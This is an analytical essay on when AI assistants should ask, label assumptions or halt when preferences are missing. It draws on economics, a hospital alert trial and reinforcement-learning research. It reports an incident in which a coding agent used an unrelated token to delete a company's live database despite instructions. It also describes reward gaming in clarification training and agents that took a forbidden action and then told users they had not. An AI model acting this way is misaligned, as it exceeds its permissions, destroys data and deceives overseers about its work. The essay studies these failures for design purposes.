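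A company should also know in advance which missing preferences will cause a halt. In Anthropic's *customize*, a skill for changing one setting at a time, Claude marks a preference the user wants to remove as [Not configured] instead of deleting it, and explains the consequences. For example, if a company removes its list of senior contacts, Claude tells the company that it will still flag serious cases but won't send them to a specific person, so the company learns this before it has an urgent case.

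The signature rule also has a gap. Suppose a lawyer has reviewed the company's positions, but they don't mention the survival period. The purchasing employee tells Claude that five years is fine, and Claude adds this to the profile. Before giving a green result, Claude checks whether a lawyer has reviewed the section on NDAs, but the skill doesn't require a separate mark for positions that someone else added later. The employee's guess could therefore help the next agreement reach signature without a lawyer's review. Claude could avoid this by recording who supplied each position and counting only those a lawyer has confirmed.

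### Requiring an active decision

Economists have studied a similar choice in workplace pensions. An employer can enrol new staff by default, leave them out by default, or require each person to decide. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) calls the last option an active decision.

Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that, until November 1997, required new full-time employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. The company then moved enrolment to a telephone line for convenience, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called. The researchers compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998.

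After three months, 69% of the people who had to decide were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The group that had to call took thirty months to reach 69%, so the form mostly sped up a choice that many people would have made eventually.

The deadline does not seem to have made people careless. On average, they chose savings rates similar to those the later group reached after thirty months. Their rates also varied less than the later group's after the researchers accounted for pay, age, sex and marital status. That is not conclusive, because people who think hard about their own circumstances might choose more varied rates.

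This was not a randomised experiment, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time, such as letting employees borrow from their savings and offering more funds. Carroll and colleagues believe these changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of requiring a decision was larger than 28 points.

They also found that prompting people to think about the decision had little effect. At another company, 1,503 employees who were not in the plan received a survey about their retirement savings. Of the 123 who replied, 3.3% (about four people) joined during the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who did not reply. Four people is a small number, but the result gives little reason to expect that a label saying "please confirm this limit" will get the limit confirmed.

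#### When a required decision is better than a default

Carroll and colleagues' model explains when to require a decision. People with an unsuitable default lose a little in every period until they change it, but changing it takes effort, and they tend to put it off. In a simplified version where the effort is always the same, the expected loss for somebody with the wrong default is

c + L × (1 − a)/a

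where c is the time it takes to change the default, L is the loss in each week before the change, and a is the chance that the person gets round to it in any given week.

Suppose that changing a setting takes 10 minutes, a wrong setting loses 2 minutes a week, and people have a 5% chance each week of correcting a wrong setting. A wrong default then lasts 19 weeks on average, so somebody who has one loses an average of 10 + 2 × 19 = 48 minutes. Requiring everyone to choose on the first day takes each person 10 minutes. If the default suits 80% of people, the average loss under it is 9.6 minutes, which is slightly better than requiring a choice. If it suits only half of them, the average loss is 24 minutes, and requiring a choice is much better. But if the weekly chance of correcting a wrong setting is 50%, the default is better in both cases.

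An active decision is best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate. A default is better when most people want the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows more than they do. Carroll and colleagues would have employees choose how much to save but give them a default investment fund, because many people know little about investing. A default at one end of the range of options can also work well, since those who want something very different have a strong reason to change it right away.

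The comparison with AI assistants is imperfect because most new employees know something about their own finances, while the purchasing employee may have no idea what secrecy period the company accepts. For that employee, the question is more like choosing a fund, so the finance director should make the active decision.

The pension form also put much less pressure on employees than a halt would. About 5% never returned it, and the company left them out of the plan without having warned them. The others probably returned it because it came with legally required forms and the personnel department sent reminders. They had a month to think and could keep working without answering. An employee who needs a mark-up by noon from an assistant that has halted is under more pressure to type something.

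Finally, the study compared a required decision only with a default of staying out, so it does not show that a required decision would be better than every default. At other companies, automatic enrollment has raised participation by more than 50 percentage points.

### Blocking a dangerous drug order

A hospital trial gives better evidence about what happens when software withholds something that people need. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and adding the antibiotic makes patients much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some went ahead anyway.

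The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to continue with the phone calls or to receive a new alert. The alert blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already taking the other. The clinician could then phone the pharmacy for an exception or state that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

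The block made clinicians less likely to enter the order again. They did not re-enter it within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 conflicts in the control group, where the computer recorded the same kind of conflict without showing an alert. Adjusted for differences between clinicians, the odds of re-entering the order were 88% lower with the alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

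But the alert also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. These four were about 8% of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The same board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

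The trial does not show whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers did not establish how much bleeding it prevented. It does show that software can do what it was designed to do and still cause harm elsewhere. The researchers found the delays because they had agreed to check for them every month. A company that counted only the unreviewed agreements its assistant had stopped would not find out about a purchase that fell through as a result.

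The wording of the alert may have contributed. It told clinicians who were ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic, after which the computer would process their order. Discontinuing it was probably quicker than phoning the pharmacy, even for a patient who needed both drugs. It is unclear whether this caused any of the four problems, but designers can expect many people to take the easiest way past a halt.

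Halting is less risky for the contract assistant than it was for the hospital's computer. A late confidentiality agreement rarely endangers anyone, and the assistant can send the agreement to a lawyer when it withholds a green result, whereas the hospital's computer just did not process the order. But the hospital had a stronger reason to halt, because it was blocking a combination it knew to be dangerous. An assistant halts because the company's preferences are missing, so many of its halts will prove unnecessary. If its default has an 80% chance of being right, four out of five halts will end with somebody confirming the default.

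Strom himself advised using such blocks "extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. He would reserve them for situations with no alternative, such as when a pregnant woman is prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. Few cases in which an assistant lacks a preference are that clear-cut.

### The costs of halting

The most obvious drawback of halting is delay. *triage-nda* gives typical turnaround times of the same day for green results, one or two business days for yellow, and three to five for red. Suppose the equipment maker receives a hundred agreements a year, and sixty would be green if a lawyer had set the positions. Leaving the positions unset adds a day or two to each of those sixty, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours of a lawyer's time. The set-up interview would take the lawyer far less time,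 but it is purchasing that has to wait, and the lawyer may not realise how many agreements the missing interview is holding up. The assistant could send the lawyer a monthly count of them.

Some people will not wait. The employee may sign the supplier's agreement unreviewed, or paste it into a general chatbot that returns a confident mark-up full of unstated assumptions. The halt would then have moved the work somewhere the company has less control over it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI assistants, but hospital staff do work around their software. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* identified eleven types of workaround, some of which bypassed the system altogether.

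Others will answer without thinking. In the same study, a nurse said of a frequent pop-up that "you don't even read what the pop-up says". *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Most of those alerts are easier to dismiss than the one in the Philadelphia trial, but the confirmation step in *NDA Review* is easy to dismiss too. Claude asks non-lawyers whether they have reviewed the agreement with a lawyer but cannot check the answer. Having the lawyer approve directly would be safer, but it would bring back the delay.

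A careless answer can do more damage than a default labelled as an assumption, because the assistant saves the answer as the company's own position and has no reason to label it or ask again.

Despite these problems, labels are not always the better choice. A label is like a passive alert, which a clinician can read or ignore without stopping work. In the systematic review, every study of passive alerts reported positive results, but none was randomised. Only interruptive alerts had support from randomised trials.

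Halting does the most harm to people who need help at once. Clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* were frustrated with alerts that they had to act on or acknowledge before continuing. The study links such interruptions to delays in starting antibiotics, which matter a great deal in sepsis. The nearest equivalent in the contract case is a supplier that will sell its last batch of a component to whoever signs today. A halt needs a quick exception for such cases, preferably one that refers them to a named person with the authority to decide. The Philadelphia hospitals had an exception and four patients still missed treatment, so the designer also has to check that people use it when they should.

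### Fail-safe defaults and permissions

The computer security principle of fail-safe defaults, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, can sound like a general argument for halting. Under this principle, a system denies access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. Part of the reasoning is that people are more likely to notice when access is wrongly denied than when it is wrongly granted, because an employee who is shut out soon complains, while an intruder who gets in has every reason to keep quiet.

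Halts have the same advantage over silent assumptions, because an employee who gets no mark-up will notice. But fail-safe defaults are rules about permission, and most missing preferences don't concern permission. An assistant with authority to prepare the mark-up does not need separate permission for every choice of wording. If it treated each missing preference as a missing permission, it would halt too often to finish the mark-up.

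Denying access also usually leaves things as they were, whereas withholding work can do harm. The principle is therefore a good reason to block an agent from unauthorised consequential actions, but not to stop it from drafting.

#### The deletion of PocketOS's database

An incident on April 24, 2026 showed the difference between telling an agent to halt and making it unable to continue. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match.

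In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the command deleted it in nine seconds, along with the recent backups.

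The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported.

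Railway agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane says that PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains and that Railway gave no warning of its wider access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious.

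The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to its earlier reasoning. But the agent clearly acted without finding out what the volume contained.

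PocketOS's preference was hardly in doubt, since no company wants to lose its live database. But the agent didn't know what else used the volume, and it didn't have permission to delete anything. Asking first would have dealt with both problems. The agent did not follow its written instruction to hold back, and no other safeguard prevented the deletion. Crane concludes that such instructions cannot be the only safeguard, and wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

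Railway chose a different remedy. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway now applies the same delay to deletion commands sent directly by software, which used to take effect at once. The delay makes a wrong guess reversible without interrupting anyone, so it avoids most of the drawbacks of halting, but somebody has to notice the deletion within two days. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company might take weeks to notice that an agent had deleted an old archive.

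### Runs where nobody can answer

Scheduled agents often work when nobody is available to reply. Anthropic's legal plugins come with instructions for setting up several of them, including one that watches for contract renewals. A scheduled agent should do the reversible work, stop before any irreversible step, leave its question where the right person will see it, and record its assumptions.

In the earlier example of the 300 supplier agreements, the assistant can record each secrecy period overnight and also prepare three versions of the sorted list, for limits of two, three and five years, so that somebody can pick one in the morning. This works when only one preference is missing and it has a few likely answers. Five undecided terms with three options each would produce 243 versions, so the assistant would do better to choose one default per term and mark every result that depends on it.

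Writing to suppliers to reopen their agreements is the irreversible step here. After the PocketOS incident, relying only on an instruction to wait would be unwise. The company can run the overnight job without access to outgoing email and let the assistant send the letters only after someone approves the list.

A question in a queue has to make sense to somebody who did not see the work. For example:

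> Does the company accept secrecy periods longer than three years? I have sorted 300 supplier agreements using three years as the limit, and 41 would move to the "acceptable" list if the limit were five. I have drafted letters to those 41 suppliers but not sent them. The finance director can decide. If nobody replies by Friday, the letters will stay unsent and I will ask the company's lawyer.

This shows the reader how much depends on the answer and what will happen without one. When the reply arrives, the assistant should check that nothing relevant has changed before acting on it. For example, one of the 41 suppliers may have signed a new agreement that last week's approval does not cover. The record of assumptions then lets the assistant redo only the work that the answer affects.

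#### When waiting is itself irreversible

Halting can also be risky. The plugin described in *commercial legal* can list every contract with a cancellation deadline in the next 90 days. Suppose a software contract renews for a year unless the company cancels by Friday, and nobody has told the agent whether to keep it. Halting would let the contract renew, but canceling could leave the company without software its factory needs. Neither outcome is easy to reverse, and the agent probably has no authority to cancel.

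The best remedy is to ask early. After two or three attempts without a reply, the agent should try somebody else. The usual reason for silence is that the person is on leave, has changed jobs or never reads that inbox, so further reminders will probably fail too. This makes the chance of hearing nothing after twelve weekly reminders higher than the roughly 1 in 4,000 it would be if each had an independent 50% chance of getting a reply.

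The company should also decide beforehand what happens if nobody responds. It might let any contract under $5,000 renew and have the agent phone a manager about anything larger. This is still a default, but somebody with authority has chosen it, so the agent can follow it without guessing.

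## Training a model to make the choice

A company can write down when its assistant should ask, label or halt, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that models respond very differently to such instructions. Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a reward score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

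### Why common training discourages questions

Many rewards come from human raters, who read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this practice teaches models to presume one reading of an ambiguous request. A clarifying question only helps a turn later, after the rater has finished, so a complete answer looks better. If the answer happens to assume the rater's own reading, the rater may not notice the guess.

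Other rewards check only the finished work, for example by running a program's tests. If nobody replies to questions during training, a model that stops to ask scores zero, while one that guesses is sometimes right. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, similarly criticize benchmarks for scoring an agent that makes a lucky guess as highly as one that asked.

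In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding correct answers to complete problems. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 84% to 94%, but on problems with a missing premise, its score for asking about the gap or otherwise acknowledging it fell from 22.8 to 8.7. For the larger Qwen3-14B, that score fell from 29.2 to 5.3.

### A worked example

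Suppose that 70% of an assistant's tasks specify every preference it needs and 30% lack one, for which its default is right half the time. A success scores 1, and an error from an unstated assumption scores 0. An error from a labelled assumption scores 0.4, because somebody may still correct it. Asking a question always gets a correct answer but subtracts 0.2 from the score. An assistant that always assumes silently then averages 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

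| Policy | Silent error scores 0 | Silent error scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume silently | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Always ask | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always label | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Label only at real gaps | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ask only at real gaps | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Under the first reward, a model that never labels and cannot tell complete tasks from incomplete ones scores higher by guessing silently than by asking. Penalising silent errors makes asking the better choice. But neither reward penalises needless labels, so labelling everything scores as well as labelling only real gaps. Subtracting 0.02 for each task with a label lowers the score to 0.89 for labelling everything and 0.904 for labelling only real gaps.

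The score of 0.4 for a labelled error is probably too high, since experiments suggest that labels help people notice few additional errors. If it were 0.1, always labelling would score only 0.865.

Asking only at real gaps is the best policy in the table, but no model recognises every gap. If silent errors score 0 and the model guesses silently whenever it does not ask, its score is

0.85 + 0.09r − 0.14f

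where r is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asks and f is the share of complete tasks on which it asks. A model that asks on half of the incomplete tasks and a third of the complete ones scores about 0.85, no better than one that never asks.

### Judging a question by the later turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to rank replies by the answers users eventually get. Suppose that half the people who ask a question about "football" mean the American game and half mean soccer. A direct answer satisfies at most half of them, so it scores at most 50%. If the model asks which game they mean, simulated users each reply and the model answers them separately, so the clarifying question can score up to 100%. A direct answer wins any tie, which discourages unnecessary questions.

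The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these rankings and tested them on AmbigQA. When the models had to ask every time, their final answers scored 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100 for overlap with the expected answers. Models trained on the same candidate questions, but with rankings from a reward model that rated single replies, scored 28.3 to 30.9. For Llama 3, the single-reply rankings gave a slightly worse result than no ranking.

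The method was less successful at teaching models when to ask. Versions that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3 to 29.1. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% from choosing at random. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. For each candidate reply, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

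score = task success + interactivity − length penalty

Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1.

One of the paper's examples shows why the later turns matter. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. Before the training, Llama 3.1 8B returned code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked what the user wanted. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code because it looked more complete. An immediate check of task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher once the reward included the next two or three turns.

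Training raised the pass rate on coding tasks from 9.3% to 13.0%, and accuracy on hard maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Prompting the original model to ask questions raised them to 11.0% and 12.5%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants, those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original, and finished 10.4% sooner. People using the prompted model took the longest, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

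However, the trained model asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions about short passages, training increased how often it asked for clarification from 16% to 53% on ambiguous questions and from 10% to 28% on clear ones. In the worked example, these rates would raise the score only from 0.851 to 0.859. The interactivity rating may contribute to the needless questions, because they can still make a conversation seem more interactive.

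### Charging for the user's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, rate each question by how much effort it takes to answer. They used a language model to shorten detailed requests into vague ones and gave a simulated user the full versions. Coding requests went from an average of 194 words to 11. A question takes low effort if the full request contains the answer, medium effort if the user thinks about it but can only say "I don't know", and high effort if the user would have to do some work, such as reading code.

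The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions take low effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It also gains reward for following the simulated user's preferences about questions, such as wanting only one at a time, and loses reward for violating them. Both amounts are added to a reward for task success.

The table compares results for a 36-billion-parameter model that had to find which parts of a program needed changing. Each figure is out of 100.

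| Training reward | Task score | Sessions with only low effort | Followed preferences about questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding only task success improved the work just as much, but the agent's questions did not become easier to answer and it followed users' preferences less often, problems that the task score did not show.

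The penalties reduced the number of questions most. In preliminary experiments without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and about half were good. With penalties it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. Adding the bonus raised these figures to 1.10 and 93%.

A weakness of this reward is that a silent error cannot score worse than any other failure, because Sun and colleagues limit the total to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts.

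The researchers also had 33 programmers use the agents in 300 sessions. The trained agent had an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions, participants thought it asked about the right number of questions. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the original and 85% for GPT-5, so it was probably rated higher than the original more for better communication than for better code. It also asked real people more high-effort questions than the other two did.

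A fixed charge for questions cannot suit everyone. Somebody who is driving may prefer a short question to a long answer, while somebody leaving for the night may want no questions at all. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore tell the model what each question and word costs, and train it with many different values. The reward is

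accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If a question would raise expected accuracy from 50 to 90, the model should ask when α is 20 but not when it is 60. It can also answer several readings of the request at once, which is worthwhile if the extra words cost less than the accuracy they add.

The trained model adjusted its behaviour to the penalties, including values it had not seen in training. Models that were only told the penalties did not adjust properly, even when they reasoned first. A per-word penalty would also apply to labels. With β at 0.1, a 20-word label would lose 2 points, which corresponds to the 0.02 in the worked example.

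### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and what to ask

A model can ask at the right moment and still ask a useless question. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019, but means only 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, learned nothing new and gave the wrong figure. A model trained with their method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

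CIGAsk adds two rewards to a score for the final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helps:

log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the right answer before and after the reply. If the reply raises this probability from 20% to 80%, its natural logarithm rises by 1.39. The method multiplies that increase by 0.3, so the question gets a reward of about 0.42. A question gets almost no reward if the reply only repeats the original request.

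The second reward depends on whether the model asked at all and on a human label for the request:

| Request | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking earns 0.6 more than not asking when the request is ambiguous and 0.3 less when it is clear. Taken alone, this reward favours asking whenever the probability that the request is ambiguous exceeds one third.

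On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, a 7-billion-parameter model never asked for clarification before reinforcement learning, and its answers scored 0.581 out of 1. After training with CIGAsk, it scored 0.795 and asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly six in ten of the model's requests for clarification were unnecessary.

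Removing each reward in turn showed that the two have different effects. Without the second reward, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous questions. Without the first, it still asked about 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were worse. The overall score also fell, to 0.607, when the model being trained, rather than the fixed copy, estimated the probabilities. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

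The next table applies the formula from the worked example to several models' rates. "Prompted Qwen2.5 7B" is the same base model as in the first CIGAsk row, instructed to decide for itself whether to ask.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Score in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen2.5 7B | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.82 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 0.86 |
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5 7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.89 |
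| CIGAsk, Gemma 2 9B | 81.3% | 3.1% | 0.92 |

The prompted model would score higher if it never asked. CollabLLM's rates come from a different test, so its row is only a rough comparison. In the last two rows, the Gemma version asked about fewer ambiguous requests than the Qwen version but scores higher, because it rarely asked needless questions when requests were clear.

CIGAsk requires knowing the right answer and whether each request is ambiguous. Datasets of factual questions can supply both. For a contract assistant, somebody would have to record what each company wanted and which requests didn't make that clear.

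### Rewards for accurate labels and for halting

Tong and colleagues come closest to rewarding labels. They trained models on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems lacked a premise, and gave each response to those problems a fixed score:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | +1.0 |
| Gives the answer as a formula containing the unknown | +0.6 |
| Declines to answer | +0.3 |
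| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the premise silently | −1.0 |

Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on incomplete problems after this training, compared with 48.7 when trained to say "I don't know" and 8.7 when rewarded only for correct answers. It learned early in training to decline, and more gradually to ask or give a formula.

Stating an assumption earns a higher reward than making it silently, but a lower one than declining to answer. This makes sense in mathematics, where an invented number usually makes the answer worthless. But with these rewards, a contract assistant that could not ask would learn to withhold the whole mark-up rather than provide one with a three-year limit labelled as an assumption. The reward also depends only on the type of response, so a false or incomplete label earns as much as an accurate one.

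None of the methods above rewards a model for labeling accurately or for halting at one consequential step while finishing the rest of the task. Both rewards seem feasible, and the proposal below describes how they might work.

#### A proposed reward for labels

Each training task would have a hidden preference and a record of which parts of the work depend on it. The judge prompt that Wen and colleagues used to separate stated assumptions from unnoticed gaps could detect whether a response contains a label. A second check would compare the label with the work. If the label gives the assumption as three years but the clause uses two, the reward should treat any error as silent, as if there were no label.

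This check has to examine what the assistant did as well as what it wrote. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its theorem about rewards that depend only on a model's text does not cover rewards that also score the record of the model's tool calls.

To test whether a label is complete, the developer could change the assumed value and run the task again. The label should list every part of the output that changes. For the secrecy period, that includes clause 4 and the sentence in the covering email.

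Each assumption in a label would carry a small penalty, such as 0.02, with a larger one for labelling something the company has already decided. The credit for a labelled error should be based on the measured rate at which readers correct such errors. If they almost never do, the model should learn to ask instead.

#### A proposed reward for halting

To train the model to halt, the developer would mark one action in each task as critical, such as emailing the supplier. A program would check the log for whether the assistant took that action before somebody set the preference. Liu and colleagues distinguish between reasons to hold back that are detectable before an agent uses any tool and reasons that emerge only during the work. The training tasks should include both kinds.

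The reward could be 1 for completing the task correctly, 0.7 for preparing everything and halting with an explanation, 0 for withholding all the work, and −3 for taking the critical action wrongly. If p is the chance that the action is right, the expected reward for acting is p − 3(1 − p), which exceeds 0.7 only when p is above 92.5%. Each task would also need a second version in which the company has already stated its preference, so that a model that always halted would earn 0.3 less than it could have on half of its tasks.

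### How rewards can go wrong

Asking about everything is a good strategy when questions carry no penalty, or when every training task is missing information. Tong and colleagues found that a training mixture with 50% incomplete problems gave the best results on those problems but lowered scores on complete ones. With 10%, the model kept more of its ordinary ability but learned less about handling missing information.

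A small penalty may still permit many bad questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded an agent with 0.3 points for each question about missing information and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under that rule, any question with more than a 25% chance of being relevant is worth asking. They kept the penalty small to encourage the agent to explore. Their 32-billion-parameter model nevertheless learned to ask more relevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database queries or software tasks also improved its questions on the other.

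Training can also give a high reward to a vague question, such as "Could you give me more details?", if the simulated user responds by revealing everything. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulated user, which gives information about the task only when asked a specific, relevant question.

Rewarding questions that sound good does not solve this. In the same study, customer-service agents completed 15.4% of tasks without clarifying questions. They completed 17.8% when a small model trained with the information-gain reward asked questions for them, but only 13.2% when the small model had trained with a judge of question quality instead.

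During CIGAsk's training, the model sometimes asked questions without seeking information from the user. It wrote a question and then a plausible answer without waiting for a reply, or only restated the request. These failures were about twice as common when training left out the reward for asking at the right time.

Penalizing the model for each label can also backfire, because it could combine ten assumptions into "this draft uses standard terms", which incurs only one penalty but gives the reader almost no information. Penalizing each assumption instead and giving no credit for vague labels would prevent this, although the model might then leave out assumptions that the reward cannot detect.

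An agent may also ask questions to avoid hard work. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for low-effort questions, the agent asked more and more questions that users could not answer or would have to research. A contract assistant with this habit might ask the employee what clause 9 says instead of reading it. The simplest defence is to check whether the answer was in a file the assistant could open.

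But a penalty for questions the user cannot answer can discourage good ones. The purchasing employee may not know how long a secrecy period the company accepts, so the reward used by Sun and colleagues could penalize a question about it. Yet that is the right question to ask if the employee passes it to the finance director. A reward for workplace assistants should therefore give credit for finding out who can decide.

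### Rewards, written principles and software rules

Developers can also train a model on written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The model can learn from the principles and the reasons for them, or a second model can grade its replies against them. Principles can cover situations for which nobody has designed a reward. For example, they can require a model to label consequential guesses honestly, which none of the methods above scores.

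However, a principle such as "ask when the ambiguity matters" leaves the model or its grader to decide how much the ambiguity must matter. If the grader's scores serve as the reward, the model can learn to get high scores without making better choices, much as training with a judge of question quality produced questions that did not help. None of the studies above compares training on principles with training on the more specific rewards, so it is unclear which would work better for missing preferences.

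Rules in the surrounding software are more reliable than training but much narrower. A model that asks for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous requests still guesses on about 13%. That may be acceptable for margin comments, but not for agreements that go straight to a supplier. An assistant without access to outgoing email cannot send any of those agreements. But software alone cannot detect a missing preference that leaves no field empty.

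Software can create such a field, though, by requiring the assistant to give a source for every term it changes: a company record, an answer from the user, or "assumed". The model would still have to judge which applies, but a program could look up the cited record or answer and detect an assumption entered under a false source. The same check could supply part of the reward during training.

Training and software rules can interfere with each other. If the software blocks every unapproved email during training, the model may learn that trying to send one does no harm. It would be better to train the model in a simulated company where unapproved emails go out and the model loses reward for sending them, and to keep the block when the assistant works for a real company.

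## Testing whether the choice is made well

A high training score shows that a model handles its training tasks and the simulated user it practised with. A company that wants to rely on an assistant needs a separate test with new tasks. Some of those tasks should include all the information the assistant needs, so that needless questions show up.

### Building the tasks

The simplest test uses pairs, each made up of a complete task and a copy that lacks one preference. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the missing preference. A few more versions show whether the assistant can tell which gaps matter. For the supplier's agreement, a set could look like this:

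| Version | What the assistant has | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A company profile that gives three years as the limit | Apply the limit without a question or a label |
| Preference missing | No limit in the profile or the files | Label its assumption or ask, depending on the stakes |
| Answer in the files | No limit in the profile, but a memo that sets one | Find the memo and apply it |
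| Gap that does not matter | No limit anywhere, but the supplier proposes only one year | Leave the clause alone |
| Irreversible step | No limit anywhere, and an instruction to email the supplier | Prepare everything and hold the email |

The tester records the hidden limit and scores the finished work against it. The limit should vary between copies of the task, because if it is always three years, an assistant that always guesses three gets full marks.

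Trinh and colleagues screened the 300 software and database tasks in HiL-Bench. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without a way to ask for the missing information, and at least one model passed it nearly 90% of the time with all of that information supplied. The first condition shows that the missing information matters, and the second shows that little else prevents success. The 5% limit is too strict for missing preferences, though, because it would exclude every task in which a sensible default is right half the time. Those are the tasks where it is hardest to choose between proceeding on a labeled default and asking a question.

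A test should include some gaps that the assistant can discover only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Showing the assistant a request and asking whether anything is missing would therefore reveal little about how it behaves halfway through a contract.

### Sorting the responses

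For each gap, a reviewer or a judge model records whether the assistant asked, proceeded on a labelled assumption, proceeded silently or halted. Giving each task a single classification would be too coarse, because an assistant can ask about the liability cap and silently assume the secrecy period in the same mark-up.

The reviewer needs the log of the assistant's actions as well as its final message. Liu and colleagues checked both on tasks where an agent should have held back. In 2.6% of those runs, the agent took the critical action and then told the user that it had not, so a reviewer who read only the message would think it had halted properly. In another 17.8%, the agent took no critical action but did not refuse or ask either. The log alone would make these runs look like proper halts too, but the user would not know why the work had stopped.

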